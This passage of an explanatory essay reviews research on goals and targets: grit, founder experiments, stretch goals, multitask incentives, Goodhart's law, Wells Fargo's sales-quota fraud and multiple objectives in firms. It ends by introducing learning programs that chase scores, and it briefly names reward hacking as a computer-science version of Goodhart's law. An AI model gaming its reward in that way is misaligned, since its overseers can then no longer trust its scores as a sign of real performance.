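If these students wanted the money, their fixed plan was to finish one puzzle before starting the next. But some may have cared more about solving a hard anagram than about a small chance of a prize, in which case they weren't making a mistake. The result may also be fragile. Miller, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Grit Is Not Correlated with Time Spent Working on Anagram Problems*, found no such correlation among 397 science and engineering students.

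There is also evidence that grit helps. Character Lab's *grit endnotes* cite studies in which new cadets' grit scores predicted who would complete the first summer at West Point, the U.S. military academy, and who would graduate four years later. Duckworth (2014) reports that grittier high school juniors in Chicago were more likely to graduate on time. But in these studies, finishing counts as success, so a cadet who leaves because she correctly judges that she would do more good as a nurse counts as a failure.

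The grit questionnaire also mixes perseverance with keeping the same interests, and four of its eight statements cover each (Willingham, 2016). One of the statements about interests is "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one", and agreeing with it lowers the score. Most of the questionnaire's power to predict performance seems to come from the perseverance half, according to research Kaufman describes in *grit bringing passion back*. That suggests the benefit comes more from sustained effort than from never changing goals. *Why Grit Requires Perseverance and Passion* argues that researchers have missed the importance of passion because the scale captures only perseverance, and that the two need to go together.

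Sometimes people should give up the goal itself, because no plan will achieve it. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Carsten Wrosch, Michael Scheier and colleagues, 2003) reports surveys of students, adults of different ages, and parents, some of whom had children with cancer. People who found it easier to let go of unattainable goals and take up new ones tended to report greater well-being. This is a correlation, and people who already feel well may find it easier to move on. Well-being is also a different standard from success at the abandoned goal. Letting go can help a person who has other goals, but it doesn't advance the abandoned one unless it frees resources that can still serve it.

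### Teaching founders to doubt their plans

The best evidence on whether people can learn to drop bad plans comes from experiments with company founders. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomized trials in Milan, Turin and London that included 759 firms in total.

In each trial, two groups of founders attended the same number of training sessions, with the same instructors and business tools. One group could use the tools however they liked. The other learned to write down a theory of why their business would work, derive predictions from it, and test them. For example, one founder who sold consumer electronics believed customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and those cards sold much better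 than the ones he advertised as ordinary products.

Research assistants then phoned the founders about once a month for up to 16 months. About a third of all the firms abandoned their projects. The training in testing raised the chance of quitting by 9.8 percentage points, and founders with this training quit about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. Their firms also earned about €7,000 more on average, though many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. Firms whose founders had this training earned more on average in all four trials, but the difference was statistically clear in only one.

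The training had a more complicated effect on *pivots*, meaning major changes to what a firm offers or whom it serves. Founders who learned to test were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once, but 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. Their total number of pivots was not clearly different. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reported the first trial, with 116 Italian startups, and found that the training increased pivoting. The later trials did not replicate this.

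Camuffo and colleagues explain these results with a threshold like the doctor's 0.3. A founder commits to an idea if its chance of success is above the threshold. Otherwise, she pivots if she expects the next idea to exceed it, and quits if she doesn't. Learning to test seems to make founders more doubtful, so fewer ideas pass. It also seems to help them choose what to try next, so they need fewer attempts.

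Nobody can know what the abandoned projects would have earned, and some might have succeeded after the trials ended. But the extra quitting did not lower average revenue, as it probably would have if founders had been dropping their best ideas. The training did not ask anyone to care less about success. A founder who pivots changes the plan but stays in business. The trials did not record whether founders who quit a project also gave up on owning a company.

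### Does early focus pay off?

Quitting early is risky because most difficult skills take years to learn. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* traces the "10,000-hour rule" to a 1993 study of top violin students, who had practiced an average of 10,000 hours by age 20. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) agree that more practice in a discipline generally predicts better performance among young people and among those below the very top.

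A review of 19 datasets covered 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. Compared with people just below their level, world-class performers had usually practiced less in their own discipline early on and more in others, and they had progressed more slowly at first. World-class athletes had played two other sports for an average of nine years. Chess players who reached the world's top three had ratings 62 points lower at age 14 than those who reached fourth to tenth place, though this comparison involves only 24 players.

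The top young performers and the top adult performers were also mostly different people. In chess, about 90% of the world's top ten players under 14 and the adult top ten were different individuals. Early success still predicts adult success. Athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as others to reach the adult ones, but the others are so much more numerous that they make up over 70% of the athletes who compete at the adult championships.

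Critics say that studying only elite performers can create the reversal. In a hypothetical group of 100 musicians, 50 are outstanding as children. Of those 50, 30 become outstanding adults, compared with 20 of the other 50, so early success helps. A researcher who studies only people who were outstanding as children, as adults or both would leave out the 30 who never were. In that sample, 60% of the early stars are outstanding adults, compared with 100% of the late developers, so early success appears to hurt.

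Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard making this objection to the review. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations and data from chess and athletics in which selection produces similar patterns. Güllich and colleagues reply to two related worries, that elite performers vary too little to compare and that extreme scores tend to become less extreme over time, by arguing that neither would turn a positive relationship into a negative one. But the kind of selection in the example can, so their reply doesn't answer Nivard. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) sensibly accepts that many top adults developed late, but warns parents not to conclude that early success or specialization holds a child back.

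The review measured what people practiced, not what they wanted, so even if broad early practice does help, it may not require a second goal. A girl who wants only to be the world's best swimmer might do gymnastics because it makes her a better learner or protects her from injury, which are two of the explanations Güllich and colleagues propose.

Their other explanation is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. In that case a fixed goal could harm the girl, who might have been much better at rowing and happier doing it. Some grit researchers agree, suggesting in the Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit* that young people may do well to hold off on lifelong goals until they understand their interests and abilities. That advice depends on people not yet knowing what they want or what they are good at. If the girl's final goal is to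 swim, discovering a talent for rowing gives her no reason to switch.

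## What single targets do to work in organizations

Unlike the girl who set herself the goal of becoming a champion swimmer, people at work usually get their goals from someone else, often as a number, such as how many calls to answer or bed nets to hand out. Researchers have tested targets like these in hundreds of experiments, mostly with good results.

### The evidence for narrow goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed *goal-setting theory* and summarized the research in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). Their main finding is that people achieve more when given a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, than when told to do their best. In reviews that pooled many experiments, the gain was between 0.42 and 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with a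 hard, specific goal did better than 66% to 79% of those told to do their best.

Latham and Baldes (1975) studied logging truck drivers who had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. The company asked them to aim for 94% and offered no extra pay. Within a few months loads rose to around 90%, which saved the company about $250,000 over nine months.

Locke and Latham think goals work partly by making people try harder and persist longer. Goals also direct attention toward whatever serves the goal and away from everything else. In one early experiment, drivers got feedback on several aspects of their driving but improved only on the ones they had goals for. So the narrowing of attention that made people miss the gorilla is also part of why targets work.

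The theory applies only when people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it, get feedback on their progress, and have no conflicting goals. The gain also shrinks as tasks get harder. Wood, Mento and Locke (1987) put it at 0.76 standard deviations for simple tasks like brainstorming and 0.42 for complex ones like running a simulated business or doing scientific work. In a simulation of air traffic control, performance goals interfered with learning the job. For tasks like this, Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal, such as finding several ways to do the task, until people know what they are doing.

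Epton, Currie and Armitage looked only at randomized trials that separated the effect of setting a goal from that of the rest of the program. Across 384 results from 16,523 people, they found a smaller average gain of about 0.34 standard deviations, which is still useful because setting a goal costs almost nothing.

Most of these experiments measured what the goal specified. If the goal was to solve anagrams, the researchers counted solved anagrams. This is a fair test of whether targets raise the number they target, but it can't show what people neglected in order to raise it.

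### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

"Goals Gone Wild", by Ordóñez and colleagues, argues that managers prescribe goals far too freely. The paper accepts that specific, challenging goals can improve performance, but compares them to a strong medicine whose side effects include neglect of whatever the goal leaves out, cheating, excessive risk-taking, less cooperation and less interest in the work itself.

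One of their main pieces of evidence was a proofreading experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger (1990). Students corrected a paragraph, supposedly for their business college's brochure, that contained mistakes in grammar and blatant mistakes in content. Students told only to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given a specific goal of correcting the grammar or the content.

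The students with the grammar goal did what the experimenters had asked, but they were less useful to anyone who wanted a good brochure. The students who were just doing their best had to work out for themselves what the paragraph needed, and the specific goal seems to have discouraged people from doing that.

Much of the article's other evidence came from business disasters. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, managers approved the Ford Pinto without all the safety checks in order to meet these goals and a tight deadline, and the car could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Their claim that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for lawsuits than to fix the design is doubtful. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz (1991) showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* that the calculation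 was written for a federal regulator and concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across all American cars.

Another example was the difficulty of finding a taxi in New York when it rains. A 1997 study suggested that drivers went home once they had earned a set amount for the day, so they worked less on the most profitable days. But Henry Farber (2015) analyzed a much larger set of trip records and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. He also found that they didn't earn more per hour in the rain.

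Locke and Latham replied with an article titled "Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?" They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes and acting like "reporters with an axe to grind", according to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*. They pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. They accepted that one experiment had linked goals to cheating, but asked whether this was a typical finding.

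Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that goal-setting experiments rarely gave anyone a chance to cheat. They defended anecdotes as a reason to investigate, though not as proof, and added one about General Motors. In 2002, GM had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company expanded its interest-free loans and "no money down" offers while losing money on each vehicle. GM was close to bankruptcy by 2009, but it had many other problems, and Ordóñez and colleagues did not claim that goals were the main cause of that year's crises.

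Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, continued the argument by asking what should count as evidence against setting goals. The critics seem right that experiments, however many there are, can't detect harms they don't measure. But a collection of disasters can't show how common the harms are, because people rarely write about firms whose targets worked.

### Cheating to reach nine words

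The experiment on cheating is more informative than the disasters. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 undergraduates play seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made words from seven letters. Some just tried to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words per round, and some of the students with this goal also earned $2 each time they reached it.

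The students then checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. Those who could earn money paid themselves from an envelope of cash. The students handed in their reports and workbooks separately and without names, so they had good reason to think they could lie safely. But each student had played an extra round with a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each report to its workbook.

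| | Do your best | Goal, no money | Goal and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with exactly eight words that students reported as nine or more | 15% | 34% | 48% |

The goals had no statistically clear effect on the number of words, perhaps because a minute is too short for extra persistence to help. They did clearly increase cheating, especially when people narrowly missed the goal. Money may have made the cheating worse, but the difference between the two groups with goals could be due to chance.

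Before the game, students with a goal rated their commitment to it. More committed students made more valid words, but commitment did not clearly predict who would cheat. The study was small, but this result is a reason to doubt that cheating comes mainly from caring too much about a goal. The students also had limits on what they would do for money. Only one took cash without first claiming to have earned it, and that student took a single dollar.

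In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Schweitzer and colleagues report that California regulators found unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. The company's chairman, Edward Brennan, admitted that its way of setting goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". The mechanics were presumably as good at fixing cars as before, but the quota gave them a reason to do repairs that weren't needed.

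### Very ambitious goals

Some managers go further and set *stretch goals*, which people can't reach just by working a bit harder. These managers hope that people will have to invent something new. Advocates usually point to companies that set such goals and did extremely well, but they chose those companies because they had succeeded. Studies of elite athletes have much the same selection problem.

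*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with a simulated airline. Players bought planes, hired staff, and set fares and marketing budgets. If they expanded faster than they could train staff, service got worse and customers left. Some players had a moderate goal of $60 million in total profit over ten years, which about half the people in earlier tests had reached. Others had a stretch goal of $315 million, which about a tenth had reached. Everyone ran the airline three times, and the researchers compared results from the last run.

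| Total profit in millions | Moderate goal | Stretch goal |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, mean | $120 | $144 |
| Managers, median | $112 | $6 |
| Managers, standard deviation | $113 | $219 |
| Students, mean | $149 | $362 |
| Students, median | $138 | $185 |
| Students, standard deviation | $115 | $527 |

The managers, who were studying for executive MBAs, mostly worked in teams of three, while the students played alone. In both experiments, stretch goals made results vary much more. None of the differences in means or medians was statistically clear, not even the managers' drop from $112 million to $6 million. With only 39 teams and 59 students, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

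Whether the extra variation is bad depends on whose goal we use. An investor who owned a small part of 50 such airlines would mostly care about the average, and could be happy with a few huge successes and many failures. An employee of one of them would probably prefer the moderate goal.

Not all the players with stretch goals were fixated on them. Just before the last run, players with the stretch goal rated their commitment at 4.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for those with the moderate goal. Gary and colleagues suggest that a large gap between goal and results leads people to try risky new strategies, and that if these fail, some try even more new strategies, some lower their goal, and those close to bankruptcy try to survive. So the disappointing results came partly from people who gave up on the target.

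### Paying for half of a job

Economists have a simple explanation of how a target can do harm even when nobody cheats or panics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output and workers would respond to bonuses. Their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others.

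In their model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer can't see the effort, only imperfect measures of the results. With one measure *x*, the wage is αx + β, where α is the bonus for each unit of *x* and β is the fixed part. The worker chooses the effort that gives the highest pay after subtracting its personal cost. The work's real value to the employer affects this choice only if the measure captures it.

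The employer wants the α that makes the following as large as possible:

value of the work − cost of the effort − ½rα²σ²

In the last term, *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² is how noisy the measure is. A larger bonus makes pay depend more on luck, and the worker needs compensation for that. In models with only one task, this is the main reason not to offer large bonuses. With several tasks, a bonus for one also draws effort away from the others.

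Suppose an outreach worker at the malaria clinic has ten hours. She spends *a* hours handing out nets, at one net an hour, and *b* hours showing families how to hang them. Let the true value of her work be √(ab), since nets that nobody hangs are useless, and so are lessons for families with no nets.

| Hours on nets (a) | Hours on lessons (b) | Nets counted | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
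| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the manager pays her for each net but not for lessons, and she finds both tasks equally tiring, she will spend all ten hours on nets. The count will rise from 5 to 10 while the true value falls from 5 to 0. With a fixed wage, she has no reason to favor either task, so she might as well split her time evenly, as the manager asks.

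A fixed wage works only if she will do some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume most people will, up to a point. But she doesn't have to do much. If she works only two hours, one on each task, the value is 1, which is still better than 0.

The result depends heavily on each task being worth little without the other. If the value were (a + b)/2 instead, ten hours on nets would be worth 5, the same as an even split, and paying for nets would do no harm. A manager could also pay one person by the net and another a fixed wage to teach. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

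They cite several patterns that fit the model. Electronics firms are more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when sales performance is hard to measure. Freelance writers may get paid by the word, while staff reporters at the same publication get a salary. Firms could have other reasons for these arrangements. Ordóñez and colleagues cite research with a similar pattern, in which firms that issued earnings reports more often were more likely to meet analysts' expectations but spent less on research and development.

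The worker in this model doesn't have to be narrow-minded. She could know the whole table and still hand out nets all day, because that is what pays. If her only final goal were to prevent malaria, she would split her time evenly without any bonus. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom show mathematically that the best bonus is zero when the worker and the employer want the same thing. Rewarding a single target can therefore ruin work that a person would do well if she cared only about its purpose.

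### When a measure stops measuring

The same example shows how Goodhart's law works. Suppose that before the clinic paid for nets, all its outreach workers split their time evenly. One who worked ten hours handed out 5 nets and produced a value of 5, and one who worked six hours handed out 3 nets and produced a value of 3. The number of nets predicted the value perfectly, but only because nobody was trying to raise it. Once the clinic pays for nets, these workers hand out 10 and 6, and neither produces anything of value.

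Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where governments hoped to control the economy by targeting measures of the money supply. Reward hacking is a version of the same problem in computer science.

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected many examples in a 1975 article that he later updated. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that judged its staff by how many complaints and returned checks they got. Customers complained when the company paid too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much, so new employees soon learned "When in doubt, pay it out!" The measure hurt the company and benefited its customers.

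Another of Kerr's examples is less convincing. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who assessed whether people could manage their own affairs got $325 if they found someone incapacitated and $125 if they didn't. In 1993, 570 of 598 completed cases ended in a finding of incapacity. Paying more for one finding is a bad way to get an opinion, but families may mostly start such cases when the person really is incapacitated, so we can't tell from the high rate how much the fees mattered. Kerr himself thought simple numerical standards could work in highly predictable parts of an organization.

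In most of these examples, people knew that the number wasn't the real goal. But people can also forget this and treat the number as the goal, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had people act as managers carrying out a company's strategy. They paid some according to one measure of the strategy's success and others according to several. Those paid on one measure were more likely to act as if it were the strategy. In a later experiment, they found that people did this less if they had helped choose the strategy.

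Surrogation is more worrying than ordinary gaming because people may stop looking for signs that the measure has failed. The malaria doctor can ignore her funder's count of patients because she still remembers what it was for. A colleague who had come to equate the count with success would have no reason to check whether the disease was spreading.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers, and it measured them by *cross-selling*, the number of products each household had. Its slogan was "Eight is great", though the average household had closer to six. Managers turned this measure into sales quotas for branch employees, who could lose their jobs for missing them.

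According to a February 2020 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, employees opened millions of accounts under false pretenses or without the customer's consent between 2002 and 2016. They forged signatures, created PINs to activate unwanted debit cards, and moved customers' money into new accounts to make the accounts look real. Some also changed customers' contact details so that the customers wouldn't find out and the bank couldn't reach them for satisfaction surveys. People at the bank called these practices "gaming".

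Senior managers in the branch banking division knew about the problem as early as 2002, and in 2005 an internal investigator described it as "spiraling out of control". But the bank kept the quotas for more than a decade. Its independent directors published an investigation in 2017, which concluded that the division's leaders had blamed individual employees instead of the sales system. The bank had fixed on a plan as well as a single target, because it could have dropped the quotas at any time and still wanted just as much profit.

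Customers were clearly worse off. Some paid fees on accounts they had never asked for, and some had their credit ratings damaged. Fees are one measure of whether the quotas also hurt the bank. In 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted 565,000 credit card applications without permission. These brought in only about $2.4 million in fees. The bank paid $185 million in penalties that year and $3 billion in the 2020 settlement, which together came to more than a thousand times the fees.

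Wells Fargo also fired about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct and lost its chief executive. From 2018 until June 2025, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017.

Nobody knows how much honest business the quotas brought in, so the bank might have come out ahead if the fake accounts had never been discovered. But those accounts cost money to open and maintain, and they kept the bank's own managers from seeing how well the strategy was working. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also found that the bank had misled investors by presenting its cross-selling figures as evidence of a successful strategy when they included many accounts that customers didn't use, need or authorize.

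## Whether one objective beats several when decision-makers have limits

Judging people on several goals can discourage the kind of fraud that occurred at Wells Fargo. If the bank had rewarded satisfied customers as well as sales, its employees would have had less reason to invent accounts. But having several goals also causes problems, especially for people with limited time and knowledge, and these problems are a serious argument for pursuing only one.

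### Why nobody can maximize two things at once

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that it is logically impossible to maximize two things at once unless they always rise and fall together, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A manager who must maximize current profits, market share and future growth has no reasoned way to choose among them. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, quote his prediction of "confusion and a lack of purpose".

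Suppose the manager of the malaria clinic has to treat as many patients as possible and keep waits as short as possible. One schedule treats 100 patients a day with a 20-minute wait, and another treats 80 with a 5-minute wait. Neither is better on both counts, so he can't choose between them from his instructions alone. If the clinic decides that an extra minute of waiting is as bad as treating one fewer patient, the first schedule scores 100 − 20 = 80 and the second scores 80 − 5 = 75, so he should pick the first. If a minute is as bad as two fewer patients, the scores are 60 and 70, and he should pick the second.

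Either rule gives him a single number to maximize, but he still cares about both patients and waits. Jensen's argument therefore shows that a maximizer needs a rule for trading goals off, not that the goal must be narrow. Jensen's preferred objective, the long-run value of the firm, is very broad, since almost everything a firm does affects it.

The argument also applies only to people trying to maximize. The clinic manager could instead accept any schedule that treats at least 75 patients and keeps waits under ten minutes. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option *satisficing*.

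Most firms don't follow Jensen's advice. Ethiraj and Levinthal also quote the management scholar Marshall Meyer, who wrote in 2002 that firms commonly had 50 to 60 top-level measures. Many firms use a "balanced scorecard", which adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the financial ones but gives little guidance on how to weigh them.

### How several goals can freeze a firm

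Ethiraj and Levinthal studied what happens when managers have several goals and can't combine them into one score. People can be in this position even when everyone in their firm wants the same thing. A chemist deciding which version of a molecule to make next can't calculate the effect on long-run profits, so her firm gives her more immediate goals, such as filing patents.

These immediate goals can conflict. A salesperson might meet a customer who would be fairly happy with the current product but much happier with one that comes out in six months. Selling her the current product helps sales but may leave her dissatisfied, while telling her to wait risks losing her to a competitor.

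In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, a firm makes 24 decisions with two options each, such as whether to find customers through cold calls or referrals. The computer draws random numbers between 0 and 1 to set how much each option contributes to each goal. The firm's score on a goal is the average contribution of its 24 choices, so a firm that chooses at random scores about 0.5.

Then, in each of 250 rounds, the firm switches one randomly chosen decision to the other option and keeps the switch only if performance improves on at least one goal and worsens on none.

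The outreach worker in the earlier example could spend an hour on nets without affecting her lessons, apart from the lost time. These simulated managers can't separate their goals, because every decision affects every goal. The goals are nearly unrelated, so a random switch has about a one-half chance of helping each one. The chance that it helps all *n* goals is therefore about (1/2)ⁿ, or one in four for two goals and one in 256 for eight.

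When a switch passes, it raises that decision's contribution to each goal by an average of 1/3, the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. A firm with n goals should therefore end up with a score of about 1/2 + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight. The simulated firms scored about 0.66, 0.58 and 0.5. With eight goals, the firm's score barely moved from where it started, even though many better combinations of decisions were available.

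Similar arithmetic gives the expected results for managers who follow other rules. The scores below are averages across all the firm's goals, including any the manager ignores.

| Number of goals | Reject any switch that harms a goal | Consider one goal and ignore the rest | Add up the effects on all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
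| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, a manager with eight goals does better by pursuing one and ignoring the other seven than by protecting all eight. But a manager who can add up the effects on all eight gains almost three times as much as one who pursues a single goal. Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that their results assume managers can't do this, and that the problem is trivial for those who can.

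### Three ways out of the freeze

Ignoring most of the goals works because half of all switches now pass. These switches are about as likely to help an ignored goal as to harm it, so on average the ignored goals stay roughly level while the chosen one improves.

Ethiraj and Levinthal tested this remedy and two others in more complicated firms. These had four departments and 120 links between decisions, so the best option for one decision often depended on others. The second remedy divided the goals among the departments, so each considered only one or two. The third gave the whole firm one goal at a time and changed it every 63 rounds if there were four goals, or every 32 if there were eight.

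Their real-life example of rotating goals is Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Its chief executive, Ryoichi Kawai, focused on quality in the early 1960s and on costs from 1965 to 1970. The company then expanded abroad, returned to cutting costs in the late 1970s, and began widening its product range in the early 1980s.

All three remedies beat the frozen firm. With four goals they worked about equally well, but with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best because someone was then looking after every goal. Under rotation, each change of goal undid some of the progress on the previous one, and with eight goals the firm also had too little time to make much progress on any of them. The gains were modest, and with four or eight goals, none of the remedies raised the overall score above about 0.56.

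The best remedy also depended on how the goals were related: picking one and sticking to it worked best when they tended to rise together, but when they tended to conflict, this harmed the other goals and rotation did better. Ethiraj and Levinthal also tried letting managers consider two, three or four of the eight goals. Scores were lower than with one goal, but the difference was not statistically clear, so the simulation is better evidence against having many goals than against having a few.

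### How realistic is the freeze?

A manager in this simulation would reject a switch that greatly helped seven goals and slightly harmed the eighth. Few real managers are that strict. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend the rule by citing evidence that people are bad at combining different kinds of gains and losses. For example, people often keep separate mental budgets for food, clothing and entertainment, even though they could move money between them.

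Some of their evidence is weaker than it looked in 2009. For example, Farber's much larger set of trip records later contradicted the 1997 study of New York taxi drivers. And people who can't combine goals perfectly may still combine them roughly, which would be enough to avoid most of the freeze.

Ethiraj and Levinthal cite some earlier research that suggests a different remedy. It found that simple formulas that add up a few factors can outperform expert judgment. They take this as a sign that people struggle to combine information in their heads, but it also means that a firm could write down how much weight each goal gets and use a formula to add up the scores. Choosing the weights would be the hard part. A computer program can easily add up eight weighted scores, so having many goals wouldn't freeze it in this way unless its designers let any single goal block a decision.

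### When it helps for everyone to pursue every goal

The Strategic Management Society's *Moving from purpose to objectives to performance* describes a later simulation by Rodolphe Durand and Harry Munro-Clark of the business school HEC Paris. They compared firms in which each manager pursued one objective with firms in which every manager pursued all of them. When managers worked separately, the firms with one objective per manager did better, as in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation.

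The result could reverse when managers copied good practices from each other. Suppose four clinics run very different malaria programs. A clinic that only makes small changes to its own program may get stuck at a local optimum. Copying a better program from another clinic changes many things at once, which can get it out. In the simulation, these larger changes could more than offset the difficulty of judging each small change against several objectives.

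This advantage appeared only when there were enough managers and they started with sufficiently different strategies, because otherwise they had little to learn from each other. The firm also had to have fewer than five objectives in total, since comparing practices on more became too difficult.

The advantage of having everyone pursue every objective also disappeared in very turbulent environments. Firms that did this coped well with moderate change, but managers who copy each other soon end up doing similar things, which leaves the firm with fewer alternatives when conditions change sharply. This is some evidence that broader goals don't always make an organization more adaptable.

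### What happened in French factories

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how much it matters in real firms. Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, compared French manufacturing firms' stated objectives, which included cutting costs, raising revenue and improving margins, with their later results. Firms generally did better on a measure when they made it an explicit objective, but worse the more other objectives they had. This was true for most objectives, in both simple and complex firms.

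According to Boston College, where Sengul worked at the time, firms in a large sample lost about half the gain from setting a goal because they were also pursuing others. Whether a firm should therefore have just one goal depends on what it wants. Suppose a goal would bring a gain of 10 points on its own and 5 points alongside others. A firm with three such goals would gain 15 points in total, more than it would from one goal alone. Sengul adds in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that the loss grows with each extra goal, so a firm can't keep gaining by adding more.

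Obloj and Sengul also found a benefit that Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation leaves out. When a firm pursued two goals at once, its results on the two measures moved together more closely. For example, firms that aimed both to raise their market share and to cut costs managed the trade-off better than firms that aimed for only one or neither. Sengul suggests that having two goals can lead a firm to look for changes that serve both, such as a new process that improves quality without reducing efficiency.

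Firms also lost less from having several goals if their managers met in person more often or received performance-based pay. Firms that relied more on information technology for coordination lost more. In the simulations, by contrast, the loss from extra goals comes from a fixed rule that managers can't avoid by talking to each other.

These firms chose their own objectives, so the numbers may partly reflect other differences between the firms. A firm in trouble might announce many goals and then do badly for unrelated reasons. Still, the study is more direct evidence than the disasters in the dispute over "Goals Gone Wild", because it includes ordinary firms that weren't chosen for their failures.

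### One goal for each person or one for the whole firm

Jensen wanted a single objective for the whole firm. Ethiraj and Levinthal's best remedy for firms with eight goals was to keep all eight but give each department only two. Conversely, a firm can have profit as its only final goal while its employees pursue patents, sales and customer satisfaction.

Giving everyone the firm's overall goal can be worse than giving them different goals. Ethiraj and Levinthal describe a 1984 simulation by Michael Cohen in which managers did better when they pursued their own unit's goals than when they pursued the overall goal. The units' goals led to a wider range of proposals, so the firm had more good ones to choose from, and this more than made up for its mistakes in choosing.

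Dividing goals works less well when departments depend heavily on each other. If the sales department promises customers quick changes to a product while the factory tries to standardize it, each can make progress on its own goal by setting back the other. Someone also has to decide which department gets which goal, or when to rotate them, and that person needs to consider all the goals together. In the simulations, the researchers made these decisions.

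Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that ordinary employees often have to do it too. They were replying to Kerr, who had called it folly to reward one thing while hoping for another. They think organizations often have to serve contradictory goals, and that removing every inconsistency from the rewards would make things worse.

Boettger and Greer give the example of a police department that officially exists to fight crime, but whose officers also do a good deal of what amounts to social work. If the department rewarded only crime fighting, both the police and the public would suffer. Another example is an employee who answers to one boss for a product and to another for a specialty such as engineering. No set of rewards can make the two bosses' demands fully consistent, so Boettger and Greer would teach people to handle conflicting demands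 instead of expecting the organization to eliminate them.

In a proofreading experiment that Boettger ran with Staw, students did better without a specific goal. This fits Boettger and Greer's argument, though the students had only a paragraph to correct. Boettger and Greer rely on examples, and they assume that people can learn to balance conflicting demands fairly well, which Ethiraj and Levinthal doubt.

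Their remaining example involves less conflict than it seems. They point out that cleaning up pollution in Eastern Europe could mean supporting a highly polluting factory for a while. Someone whose only final goal was a clean environment might also support the factory, if closing it at once would ruin the plan meant to pay for the cleanup.

The malaria doctor can use rotation in a similar way. She might spend one month thinking only about her vaccine trial and the next only about raising money, because she can't do both well at once. She chooses each month's focus by asking what would do most to end malaria. That gives her a rule for trading off her instrumental goals, which Jensen said a manager needs, though she may still find it hard to estimate how much each goal would help.

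## Why a learning program may do better by not aiming only at its score

The malaria doctor can estimate how much a month of fund-raising would help end malaria, even if only by guessing. Many learning programs have no way to make such an estimate, so they try something, measure its score, and build on whatever scored well.

Aiming only at the score can go wrong in two ways. Each step that raises the score may take the program further into a dead end. Or the program may lack the time, foresight or memory to connect a useful action with the points it brings much later. In both cases, the program can end up with a higher score if its builders reward it for something besides the score.

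### When a rising score leads to a dead end

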